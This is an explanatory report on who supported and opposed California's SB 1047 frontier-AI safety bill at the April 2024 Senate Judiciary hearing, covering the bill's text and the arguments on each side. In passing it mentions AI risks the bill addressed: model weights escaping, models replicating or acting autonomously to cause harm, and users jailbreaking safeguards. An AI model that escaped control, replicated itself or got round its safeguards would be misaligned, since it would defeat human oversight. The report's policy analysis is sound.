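# Who supported and opposed SB 1047 at the California Senate Judiciary Committee, and how their arguments changed in 2024

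## What the bill required in April 2024 and how positions enter the record

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill to impose safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7, 2024. Both houses of the Legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The Senate Judiciary Committee held the bill's first hearing on April 2. The committee's staff wrote a 38-page report for the hearing, known as a committee analysis, which ends by listing 41 organizations in support and nine in opposition.

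Those organizations were arguing about the March 20 version of the bill, which was the one before the committee and which most later commentary does not describe. According to LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *CA SB1047* (2024), the committee approved the bill by nine votes to none, and an amended version followed on April 8. That version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), made only small changes. It reworded the definition of artificial intelligence, corrected a drafting error and added two coauthors. It also preserves the March wording, because it shows deletions beside additions. On April 16 the California Legislature printed another version, which replaced the bill's central term, "positive safety determination", with "limited duty exemption", and larger changes followed in the summer.

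### The text of March 20

The bill applied to a "covered model", which it defined by two tests. A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, and the total number of steps is the usual measure of how much computing went into a model. A model trained with less computation was also covered if one could reasonably expect it to do as well, on commonly used benchmarks, as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Because training methods improve, a developer in 2027 might match such a 2024 model with a tenth of the computation, and the second test would still cover the new model.

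The first test also included the words "in 2024", which a court could have read as exempting models trained in later years. Staff treated the words as a leftover from an earlier draft, and Wiener agreed to strike them.

The bill's threshold was 10^26 operations, the same figure that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used for its reporting rules. Wiener told the committee's staff that the biggest models so far had probably used about 10^25, a tenth of that. In the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), he said that training a model that reached the threshold would typically cost more than $100 million, and that the bill covered only "systems that don't even exist yet today". In the committee analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), staff wrote that the threshold was out of reach "for all but a handful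 of entities". They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier models, though by Wiener's figures no existing model had reached the threshold. The $100 million was an estimate and had no legal force in April. A cost test of that size was added to the definition later, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a June hearing, covers it.

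A "hazardous capability" was a model's capacity to enable certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model:

- mass casualties from the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million of damage or more
- damage on the same scale by a model acting autonomously, in ways that would be criminal if a person did them
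- other threats to public safety "of comparable severity"

Because the definition compared the world with the model to a world without it, help that a malicious user could get just as easily elsewhere would not make a model hazardous. But the definition did cover capabilities that emerged only after outside experts modified the model to bring them out, for example by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data.

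A "positive safety determination" was a developer's finding that it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The finding had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for later modifications. A developer could also make the finding by comparing the planned model with one that already had a determination, or with a smaller one that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", if the planned model would score lower on every relevant benchmark and have no greater general capability. Developers could not use this comparison for a model meant to outperform all earlier ones.

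The bill placed its main duties on the developer of the original model, not on people who built on it. It defined a "derivative model" as a copy of an existing model, modified or not, or an existing model combined with other software. A model trained independently from the start was not derivative, however closely it resembled a rival's.

The March version revised the original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which had left the performance test to "industry best practices and relevant standard setting organizations". The March version also added a clause protecting a developer who made a good-faith mistake about safety before training, reported it within 30 days of finishing training, and stopped running the model until it complied.

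### A developer's duties, in order

Before training a model, the developer had to determine whether it could make a positive safety determination, taking into account "all covered guidance", which ranged from federal standards to industry best practices. The bill allowed a developer to conclude that it could not, and staff thought most developers would have to. A developer that could make the determination sent a certificate with its reasons to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, and was then exempt from most of the remaining duties.

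A developer that answered no could still train the model if it met certain conditions. It had to use cybersecurity to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) from escape and from theft, including by well-resourced attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant promptly stopping the model, all copies and all derivative models. The definition covered computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person" but didn't specify which person, so it was unclear whether a developer had to be able to stop copies that others had downloaded. Staff left out this qualifier when they paraphrased the requirement as a "kill switch" reaching all computers and storage devices.

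The developer also needed a written safety and security protocol. It had to describe the tests, and the results that would rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. It also had to state the conditions that would trigger a shutdown. The developer had to review the protocol every year, give the Frontier Model Division a copy, and appoint senior staff to make sure employees followed it. Even then, the developer could not start training while there remained an "unreasonable risk" that an individual, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms.

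After training, the developer tested the model under its protocol and reconsidered whether it could make a positive safety determination. If it could, it certified the result to the Division along with its methods and findings. If it could not, it could still release the model, but it had to adopt reasonable safeguards against misuse, impose reasonable requirements on anyone building derivative models, and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace harmful actions to the model and the user responsible. The bill also prohibited commercial, public or widespread use while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It could therefore stop a model before training or before release, and both prohibitions depended on the phrase "unreasonable risk", which the text did not define.

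After release, developers still had to re-examine their safeguards periodically. If a model had no positive safety determination, its developer also had to certify compliance every year in a document signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Developers had to report safety incidents to the Division within 72 hours of learning of one, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Incidents included unauthorized use of a hazardous capability, sustained unsafe behavior that no user had asked for, and, for models without a positive safety determination, the theft or escape of the weights.

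### Enforcement and the new state bodies

The perjury provision that opponents would attack was narrower than the bill's reputation suggests. The words "under penalty of perjury" appear in the clause on the determination made before training, but not in the clause on certification after testing. However, the official digest at the head of the bill links the annual certificates to an expansion of the crime of perjury.

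The state Attorney General would enforce the bill through civil suits. Staff wrote that the bill authorized these suits, but the text required them. If there was "reasonable cause" to believe a violation had occurred, the Attorney General "shall commence a civil action". A court could order a developer to stop, or even to delete the model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. In one passage, staff wrote that this limit also covered damages and shutdown orders. In the bill, it applied only to injunctions and similar preventive orders, so a court could have imposed a fine even if no harm had occurred.

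The fine could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. A developer with $100 million in non-labor costs, mostly for computing, risked a fine of up to $10 million for the first violation and up to $30 million for the next. The size of the harm was not part of the calculation. A cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage, the bill's threshold, would have cost its victims fifty times that developer's maximum first fine, though the court could also award them damages.

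The Frontier Model Division would have been part of the California Department of Technology. It would have received the certificates and incident reports, issued guidance, accredited outside auditors and advised the Attorney General. CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing cluster for research into safe AI and for "equitable innovation", depended on funding from the Legislature. The pricing rules required companies that sold access to covered models or to large computing clusters to publish uniform price schedules, and barred unlawful discrimination in price or access. Cluster operators also had to check the identity and purpose of any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model. The bill defined a "computing cluster" as one capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, which at full theoretical speed would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

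### How an organization comes to be listed

In the Legislature, the author of a bill is the legislator who carries it, in this case Wiener. A sponsor is an outside organization that backs a bill from the start and helps draft and promote it. SB 1047 had three sponsors, which staff labeled at the top of the support list. Everyone else on the support and opposition lists was there because of a position letter.

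An organization sends the California Senate Judiciary Committee a letter for or against the bill, and staff add its name to the analysis. The committee's current web page, *Welcome to the Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary*, sets the deadline at noon on the Tuesday before the hearing and warns that later letters may not be included in the analysis. The committee had the same rule in the 2021–22 session. For the SB 1047 hearing, that rule gives a deadline of March 26, 2024, the same date staff last checked the web links in their analysis. An organization that wanted to respond to the March 20 text therefore had six days, including a weekend. The lists of supporters and opponents carry no dates, so readers can't tell from them whether a letter addressed the March 20 text or the February original.

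Committee staff can choose how to use the letters they receive. Another Senate committee, the Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, tells correspondents in its *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* that it may summarize, quote or cite their letters. In the SB 1047 analysis, Judiciary Committee staff quoted four of the 41 supporters: the three sponsors and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. From the opposition, they quoted Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and a coalition letter (one letter from several organizations) led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber).

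The hearing provides a second, less detailed record of positions. Committee chair Thomas Umberg allowed each side two main witnesses, with two minutes each. Anyone else in the room could then come to the microphone and give only a name, an affiliation and a position, which legislators call "me too" testimony. Two of the sponsors were the main witnesses in support, and CalChamber and Chamber of Progress were the main witnesses in opposition. Two more organizations then registered support and two registered opposition, so four of the 41 listed supporters and four of the nine listed opponents spoke. One woman also opposed the bill in her own name. She is on neither list, and neither are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the prominent AI researchers whose endorsements staff quoted at length in the body of the analysis.

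Staff list each organization by name, without saying how many members or employees it has or who funds it, so a trade association for hundreds of companies takes up the same one line as a small startup. An organization could also be listed without having written its own letter. Umberg said at the hearing that the committee had "only gotten two letters in opposition", along with "a bazillion phone calls". Since nine opponents were listed, most of them must have signed the coalition's letter.

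Committees count joint letters differently. The California Senate Human Services Committee asks for every organization's insignia and signature on a joint letter, and may still record it as a single letter. For one Assembly committee, the California State Assembly's *Position Letters* requires a signature from someone with authority to state the organization's official position. Under such rules, a listing is good evidence that an organization took a side, but little evidence of how much work it did or how strongly it held that position.

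The lists also leave out conditions and reservations. Some Senate committees, including the one whose rules appear in the California State Senate's *Letters of Support and Opposition*, do not list conditional positions such as "support if amended." Another committee's rules, in the California State Senate's *Policy on Support and Opposition Letters*, require an organization that changes its position to send a new letter. Organizations listed simply as supporters can also have reservations. The Future of Life Institute supported SB 1047 but asked Wiener to remove the $500 million damage thresholds and provide for independent audits. Those requests appear only in the quotations in the analysis.

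Absence from a list is even weaker evidence. At a 2026 hearing on an unrelated bill, a consumer advocate told senators that three allied groups also supported it but had sent their letter too late for the analysis, according to a CalMatters transcript. The letters are also hard to consult. They are public records, but as CalMatters (2026) reported, the Legislature does not post them online, and two Assembly members introduced bills in February 2026 to require it to do so. For 37 of SB 1047's 41 supporters, the analysis lists a name and a side but no argument.

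## The 41 supporters and their case

Below the sponsors, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the other 38 supporters in alphabetical order. Sorted by kind, all 41 were:

| Kind | Supporters |
| --- | --- |
| Sponsors (3) | Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Economic Security Project Action; Encode Justice |
| AI safety research, training and student groups (8) | AI Safety Student Team (Harvard); Apart Research; Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative; FAR AI; MIT AI Alignment; ML Alignment & Theory Scholars; Nonlinear; Redwood Research |
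| Policy and other nonprofits (7) | Civic AI Security Program; Foresight Institute; ForHumanity; Future of Life Institute; KIRA Center for AI Risks & Impacts; Panoplia Laboratories; The Future Society |
| Technology and biotechnology companies (8) | AE Studio; Depict.ai; Elicit; Fathom Radiant; General Agents; General Proximity; Gladstone AI; Imbue |
| Investors (3) | Higher Ground Labs; Lionheart Ventures; Mythos Ventures |
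| Labor (1) | District Council of Iron Workers of the State of California and Vicinity |
| Grassroots politics (1) | Indivisible CA StateStrong |
| Not clear from the analysis (10) | Causative Labs; Denizen; Enh Alpha LLC; Loveable Labs Incorporated; Momentum; New Media Studio; Normative; Paper Farms; Safe AI Future; White Space Marketing Group |

"Alignment", which appears in several of these names, means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Redwood Research and FAR AI do technical work on that problem, and ML Alignment & Theory Scholars trains people who are new to it.

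Panoplia Laboratories is a nonprofit that develops broad-spectrum antivirals, according to one of its founders in Asimov Press' *Day Zero Antivirals for Future Pandemics*. On a fundraising page, Manifund's *design and testing of broad spectrum antivirals*, it listed its location as Cambridge, Massachusetts, the same city as the Harvard and MIT student groups, and estimated that its first project would cost $300,000. Its work has since moved closer to the subject of the bill and now includes a study of whether language models can help people with little laboratory experience carry out biological tasks, according to MTEC's profile *Panoplia Laboratories*.

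Some of the ten names in the last row clearly belong to businesses. Enh Alpha is a limited liability company, and White Space Marketing Group is presumably a marketing firm. Normative may well be the Swedish company of that name that sells carbon accounting software. It is unclear what kind of organizations Denizen, Momentum and Paper Farms are, because staff gave no addresses or descriptions.

The analysis is also inconsistent about who the supporters were. In their summary, staff wrote that "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" backed the bill, but they listed only one labor organization, the Iron Workers' district council, and did not give its reasons. They called the third sponsor Economic Security California Action in the summary and Economic Security Project Action in the list. Economic Security California is the state branch of the Economic Security Project, a national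 nonprofit, so the two names probably refer to the same sponsor. Staff also attributed one sponsor's letter to the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco, but the sponsor was its affiliated advocacy group, the Action Fund.

### What the sponsors argued

The Center for AI Safety argued mainly from expert warnings. Its letter cited a one-sentence statement, which the Center had organized in 2023, in which hundreds of researchers and executives said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The letter also cited news from the previous week. Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had warned that unchecked AI could lead to a financial meltdown, and scientists from the US and China had called for "red lines" around some kinds of AI development. Developers had demonstrated AI agents that could write code and take hundreds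 of actions without human oversight.

The letter's most specific evidence came from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that had tested early versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. METR had written that developers of systems more capable than Claude and GPT-4 needed to check whether those systems could replicate autonomously or cause catastrophic harm, because "it's no longer obvious that they won't be able to". METR was saying only that these dangers could no longer be ruled out, which is a stronger argument for requiring tests than for a prohibition. Gensler's warning is weaker support for the bill, because the bill did not list a financial crash among its harms.

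Wiener explained the argument about the next generation of models more fully to staff. He wrote that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computation used to train it, but that its performance on any one task is harder to predict. A developer therefore could not know in advance whether a much larger model would acquire a particular dangerous skill. He argued that because testing suggested existing models had no hazardous capabilities but showed "warning signs", 10^26 operations was a sensible point at which to start checking.

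Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI policy, stressed how few companies the bill would affect. In its letter, the group summarized the bill as four safeguards: testing before release, cybersecurity, limits on any dangerous abilities that testing revealed, and monitoring after release, with shutdown if necessary. Like Wiener, the group put the cost of reaching the threshold at $100 million or more, and wrote that the law "doesn't burden smaller AI startups" or businesses and academics who use AI tools.

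That fairly described the computation threshold, but not the whole bill. In the passage that staff quoted, Encode Justice mentioned neither the performance test nor the duties that began before training. The bill could also have indirectly affected a small company that built on someone else's covered model, through conditions set by the original developer.

The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, based its case on market concentration rather than catastrophe. It wrote that AI was "among America's most concentrated markets", with Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlling access to both cloud computing and large models. Those companies also owned businesses that supplied AI developers and businesses that competed with them, and could offer better prices or deals to the firms they favored, putting other startups at a disadvantage. The group wanted developers of frontier models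 and cloud companies to charge fair, transparent prices, and it wrote that the bill "disallows price discrimination".

The bill's ban was narrower than that, and cloud operators could still give discounts to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers. The duty to publish prices would probably have helped a small customer more than the ban. The group also supported CalCompute as a second way for people outside the big companies to get computing power. Industry opponents argued that the bill would instead entrench the largest firms.

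### The testimony

Sneha Revanur, who spoke first for the sponsors, was 19 and had founded Encode Justice in San Jose in 2020. According to the CalMatters transcript, she told senators that society had already failed to rein in social media and that she had seen her peers grow addicted to screens. She said AI was advancing even faster, and she was "scared that the risks of severe harm could be compounding, too". Her examples were two new OpenAI products, Sora, which generates realistic video from a short text prompt, and Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a brief recording. They showed how quickly the technology was moving, but much of what worried her fell outside the bill, which addressed harms on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

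Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, largely repeated the letter's recent warnings. He added that four years earlier OpenAI's GPT models had "struggled to count to 10", while current systems could write software and steer robots. He also cited the concern in President Biden's 2023 executive order that the next generation of models might enable new attacks on critical infrastructure or help someone develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which were close to the harms in the bill. Umberg told him to wrap up before he had finished.

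Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action and Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute then each stated their support in one sentence, so senators received the argument about market concentration mostly in writing. Wiener had also brought METR's policy director, Chris Painter, to answer technical questions, though METR was not a listed supporter.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio share a Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind current AI. Staff quoted both in reply to an opponent's claim that the dangers were imaginary. Hinton wrote that when he was training early AI algorithms forty years earlier, nobody, including him, would have predicted how far the field would go. He called the bill "a very sensible approach" and wanted "legislation with real teeth". Bengio wrote that AI systems above a certain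 level of capability could threaten democracies and public safety, and that developers should test them and take appropriate safety measures. He called the bill "a major step toward the requirements that I've recommended to legislators", which suggests he would have gone further.

Both statements had already appeared in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the February press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office announcing the bill, so neither was written about the text before the committee. Wiener had revised the bill by April, though neither statement discussed the provisions he changed. The statements support the claim that the risks deserved legislation, but they are much weaker evidence that a developer could comply with this bill. Wiener told senators at the hearing that the two researchers had "officially endorsed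 this legislation". Calvin was more accurate when he said they had endorsed its approach.

### A supporter that wanted a stronger bill

Of the supporters whose letters staff quoted, the Future of Life Institute had the most reservations. In 2023 it had published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. SB 1047 imposed no such pause, but the institute supported it and requested changes.

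It objected first to the $500 million damage threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, which it called "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in preliminary testing. A developer might establish that a model could help someone break into a power company's network, but it would be much harder to predict whether the resulting blackout would cost $400 million or $600 million. The institute wanted Wiener to remove the figure. It also wanted the bill to count property damage from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for which it counted only mass casualties.

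These changes would have made the definition easier to apply but also much wider, because fairly small attacks on infrastructure could then have met it. That is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' assurances that the bill dealt only with extreme dangers.

The institute pointed out that the bill told developers to use outside auditors "as appropriate", which left the decision to them. Big technology companies, it wrote, "should not be grading their own homework". It suggested that Wiener either let the Frontier Model Division audit developers itself or require audits by independent firms that the Division had certified. Staff were sympathetic, and wrote that reliance on independent audits "may be critical" given how complex the oversight would be.

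The institute's last request concerned CalCompute. The bill allowed the Department of Technology to accept private donations for the cluster, and the most likely donors were the large companies the bill would regulate. The institute feared that if the public project depended on their money, these companies would gain influence over it, and that this might also weaken later attempts at regulation. It asked for limits on donors' influence and for public money to come first where possible. Staff also suggested stronger transparency and accountability rules to keep industry from taking over the project.

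Wiener told the committee that other people had pressed him to go further by having the state license developers, or approve models before training or release. He said he had included neither proposal in the bill.

### How many startups?

Wiener told the committee that the bill had "a growing coalition with a lot of startups that are supporting it". On the April list, eight supporters are recognizable as technology or biotechnology companies, and a few of those are startups only in a loose sense. For example, AE Studio is a software consultancy that also does alignment research, and Gladstone AI advises governments on AI risk. If all ten unclear names were also startups, the total would be 18.

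Whether eighteen startups is "a lot" depends on the comparison. The opposition list had no individual startups, only associations and advocacy groups. But NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's trade association, wrote in a letter against the bill that more than 4,200 California AI startups had raised money since 2020. Eighteen would be less than half of one percent of them, and not every company on the supporters' list was Californian. More than 140 technology companies later signed a letter criticizing the bill, organized by the startup investor Y Combinator, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

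The list probably left out some sympathetic founders, however. In February, Senator Scott Wiener's office had quoted two founders whose companies were not on the April list. Evan Conrad, founder of the San Francisco Compute Company, called the bill "good, reasonable policy", and Eric Ries, a co-founder of Answer.AI, wanted large labs to take precautions without burdening small companies.

Several of the startups and investors that supported the bill were already interested in AI risk. When Mythos Ventures announced its first fund in 2023, it wrote that advanced AI could cause large-scale loss of life and that the firm was "committed to reducing baseline AI risk". Its founder, Vishal Maini, was a former Google DeepMind researcher (Bloomberg, *Google DeepMind Alum Raises $14 Million for New AI Venture Firm*, 2023). One of the fund's first investments was Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant,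 so two of the 41 supporters were an investor and a company it partly owned. In 2025, Elicit's chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller, also endorsed Senator Scott Wiener's later AI bill, SB 53, in a statement released by Wiener's office.

Lionheart Ventures invests in AI and mental health. *Lionheart Ventures*, an internship notice from St Anne's College, Oxford, lists an interest in existential risk as a bonus for applicants, and a former intern describes lowering that risk as the firm's goal.

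The evidence is weaker for General Proximity, which Axios (2024) described as a drug discovery company. FinSMEs, a site that reports funding rounds, named Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among General Proximity's investors, but that report came after the hearing, and an investor's employer is a poor indicator of a company's politics. Y Combinator also invested in the company.

These founders' prior interest in AI risk makes them a poor sample of California startups, though it does not make their support less sincere. Wiener himself described them as people who "understand what the risks are". They also had little to lose. Wiener told staff that the vast majority of AI startups would have "zero new duties" under the bill, although a later campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, put it at "little or no new duties". Companies building frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic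 and Google, had the most direct knowledge of what compliance would cost, and none of those three was among the 41.

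## The nine opponents, their case and the committee's answers

The two opposition letters that Umberg counted were probably Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) and one that CalChamber (2024) sent on behalf of eight organizations. Together they account for all nine listed opponents.

| Opponent | Whom it represents | At the April 2 hearing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association of National Advertisers | Companies that advertise | Did not speak |
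| California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) | Businesses of all kinds | Ronak Daylami, main witness |
| California Manufacturers and Technology Association | Manufacturers in the state | Did not speak |
| Chamber of Progress | Technology companies, from the center-left | Jess Miers, main witness |
| Civil Justice Association of California | Businesses that want to limit lawsuits | Did not speak |
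| Computer and Communications Industry Association | Internet, computing and telecommunications companies | Naomi Padron, stated opposition |
| Insights Association | Market research and data analytics firms | Did not speak |
| Software and Information Industry Association | Software and information companies | Did not speak |
| TechNet | Technology chief executives and senior executives | Dylan Hoffman, stated opposition |

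The CalMatters transcript wrongly gives Miers's name as "Jess Meyers" and Padron's as "Neowe Pajona." According to CalChamber, Daylami had been chief consultant to the Assembly privacy committee, which would take up SB 1047 in June.

The coalition letter does not explain what advertisers or market researchers stood to lose, and most of them would only have used frontier models, not developed them. The Civil Justice Association's interest is easier to guess, since the bill gave the state a new way to sue companies.

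CalChamber's letter, dated March 26, the committee's deadline, addressed the bill's March 20 text. Chamber of Progress had written on March 11, before that text appeared, and used the bill's original title. Miers repeated most of the same objections on April 2, so the revisions evidently had not satisfied her organization.

### Which AI developers belonged to these groups

No leading AI developer took a side in its own name, but several helped fund one of the opponents, Chamber of Progress. Adam Kovacevich, who had led Google's policy team, founded the group in 2021 with Amazon, Google and Facebook among its first partners, according to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021). At the hearing, Wiener named Google, Amazon and Meta (Facebook's parent company) as members. The partners contribute money but have no seats on the board. In its National Law Review profile,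 *Chamber of Progress*, the group says that partners have no vote or veto over its positions and that it does not speak for individual companies.

TechNet's membership at the time of the hearing is harder to establish. TechNet announced on June 6, 2024, two months after the hearing, that Anthropic had joined. TechNet's *Member Announcements* puts OpenAI's arrival just before Anthropic's but gives no date, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was a member on April 2. Senior executives of Google and Amazon appear on a TechNet leadership list from about April 2025, but the list does not show whether their companies belonged a year earlier. Membership also does not show what any of these companies thought of the bill.

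### Certifying a model before training it

The coalition argued that the bill put developers in "a perpetual catch-22". Developers find out what a model can do by training it and then testing it. According to the letter, the bill required a positive safety determination before training, so developers could not gather the evidence they needed to begin.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff replied that the coalition had misread the bill, which only required a developer to "determine whether it can make" the determination. A developer that could not make it could still train the model under other safeguards.

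Staff were right about the wording, but even a developer without a determination still had to judge a model nobody had tested, because it had to rule out an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm before it started training. That judgment was easier than finding the model harmless, since good security and a shutdown plan could lower the risk, but a cautious developer might still have hesitated.

Both groups of opponents also doubted that a developer could make the determination even with test results. The determination had to allow for outside experts' modifications and for a safety margin of unstated size. Miers told senators that no one could build a system "devoid of potential hazards", and that even developers could not fully explain how their models reached decisions. The difficulty of explaining those decisions is at least as good a reason to test the models as to oppose the bill.

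The coalition said the standard meant certifying that a model was "safe from any possibility that it could be hazardous". The bill set a considerably weaker standard, asking developers to "reasonably exclude" a short list of catastrophic capabilities. It is hard to say how much weaker, and staff shared that concern, writing that the bill relied on reasonableness in so many definitions and standards that people might struggle to interpret it.

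The duty to follow "all covered guidance" raised the same difficulty. The coalition wrote that the industry had not yet settled on best practices, and suggested waiting for the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new federal body, to finish its work. Wiener said he had left the definition open on purpose because the field would keep changing. Staff still found the language "arguably overly vague", and Wiener promised to keep working on it.

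Staff answered the broader complaint that the requirements were unworkable by saying that the companies had already accepted similar ones. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised the White House that they would test models before release and protect unreleased weights. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate that his company spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. These examples show that testing before release was practical, but they are weak evidence about the bill's duties before training. Companies also did not risk a fine for breaking a voluntary promise.

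### Whether size measures danger

The coalition also objected to the bill's performance test because it saw "little to no certainty" about what the test meant in practice. Staff agreed that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity" and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted as commonly used. Wiener promised to clarify it. At the hearing, Umberg said he had heard that the count of operations would soon be out of date, and he suggested letting the Frontier Model Division change the measure. Wiener had not considered this but was willing to discuss it.

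Neither staff nor Wiener directly answered the coalition's more basic objection, that a small malicious model could be more dangerous than a large one built responsibly. Wiener came closest when he argued that the next, much larger models might have dangerous skills that no one could predict. That is a good reason to start with the largest models, but it does not show that smaller ones are safe. A model trained narrowly on biological data, for example, might fall far below the threshold and still help someone make a weapon. But the coalition did not ask Wiener to cover such models, and it complained throughout its letter that the bill was already too broad.

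### Misuse and open-source release

The coalition argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly, which means publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. It said developers would have to build in a full shutdown and might be liable for uses "over which they have no control". Daylami told senators that this included cases in which a third party "effectively jailbreaks the model" by getting around its safeguards. The coalition wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable, and Chamber of Progress likewise wanted the law to address problematic users and applications.

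Staff quoted four passages from the coalition's letter but did not quote or respond to this one. At the hearing, Wiener called open source "incredibly important" and mentioned that the bill would create an advisory council on it. The council could have recommended changes later, but it would not have helped a developer shut down a copy of its model on someone else's computer.

The coalition overstated some of its objections. It wrote of liability "automatically defaulting to the developer", but the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its own duties, many of which required only reasonable precautions. The coalition also wrote that developers would have to monitor every downstream use in order to report safety incidents, but they would have had to report only incidents that they knew of or had good reason to suspect. Its objection to the shutdown requirement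 was stronger, at least for models without a positive safety determination, and nobody answered it on April 2. CalChamber's *2025 Business Issues Privacy and Cybersecurity Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still lists full shutdowns, liability and open source among its unaddressed concerns.

Umberg had a related worry about the bill making defendants jointly and severally liable, which lets a court collect the whole sum from any one of them. He imagined an American company that was 1 percent responsible for a disaster having to pay all the damages because the company responsible for the other 99 percent was overseas. Wiener said the provision was meant to stop a company from escaping liability because a jury had put most of the blame on someone abroad. He agreed to add protections against extreme outcomes.

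### Penalties and cloud companies

The coalition considered it unfair to demand certificates under penalty of perjury when the necessary certainty was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". It also objected to the fines and to the power to order a model's deletion. Staff described these penalties but did not defend the perjury clause.

Umberg, a lawyer, pointed out that the bill did not define the "reasonable cause" that would trigger a lawsuit, and that its protection for good-faith errors seemed to clash with a later clause on unreasonable safety determinations. Wiener agreed that both needed work. Umberg also noted that the bill did not provide for punitive damages. Wiener was happy to work on adding them, which would have made the bill harsher.

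On the duties of cloud companies, the coalition asked who "operates" a computing cluster: the owner of the cluster, of the software that runs it, or of the instance in use. It also objected to requiring operators to collect customers' personal details and predict whether a customer meant to deploy a covered model. Staff noted that the duties would apply to very few customers, but this did not resolve which company had to do the checking.

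### Leaving it to Washington

The coalition wrote that the federal government was already dealing with the problem. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was preparing testing guidelines for large models, and President Biden's executive order required developers to report to the government. The coalition argued that a separate California system would confuse developers and encourage them to move to other states.

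Wiener raised this objection himself before the opponents spoke. He asked how many laws Congress had passed on social media and data privacy. Later he recalled that lobbyists had told him in 2018 to leave net neutrality to Congress, which still had not acted six years later. If Congress did pass an AI law, he said, it could override California's.

Wiener's remarks about Congress are a strong reply to anyone who wants to wait for federal legislation, but the coalition's letter relied mainly on the work of federal agencies, which were acting. The bill's text is a better reply to the coalition, because it used the executive order's computation threshold and required developers to consider NIST's guidance, among other standards. The main danger of conflict with the agencies' work came from the Frontier Model Division's own guidance. The coalition raised that danger, and Wiener's remarks did not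 address it.

### Whether the danger was real

Chamber of Progress was the only opponent to dispute the danger itself. It wrote that the bill forced developers "to engage in speculative fiction" about nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". Committee staff answered that this contradicted industry leaders' public statements. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as had Hinton and Bengio.

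The signatures show how far Chamber of Progress was from the stated views of people who ran the leading laboratories, including one owned by one of its founding partners. They are not evidence that the next model would be dangerous, but staff's reply established that danger was a serious possibility, which was enough to justify a law that mainly required testing and precautions.

The other opponents did not make this argument. The coalition wrote about "very real risks" from small malicious models and warned about dangerous models developed outside California. Miers did not repeat the argument at the hearing, and said the bill raised "legitimate concerns".

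### Startups and derivative models

In its letter, Chamber of Progress argued that the bill favored the largest companies' models and "derivative models" built on them, so fewer newcomers would train their own. The coalition made almost the opposite complaint, that the bill "scopes in any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users". Both were partly right, because people who modified a model had few duties, but its original developer had to plan for what they might do.

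Umberg asked how the bill favored large companies. Miers replied that a derivative model was one "already in the marketplace", while a non-derivative model came from a new entrant. The bill did not define the terms that way, and a new model trained from scratch would have been non-derivative whether it came from OpenAI or a startup. The distinction helped companies that built on other people's models, and many of those companies were startups.

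Miers made a better point when she said that new companies might soon reach the threshold. She cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If the cost of training halved every two years, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $25 million four years later, and the April bill had no cost test to exempt it. Umberg called her point "a legitimate concern" and asked the opponents for amendment language.

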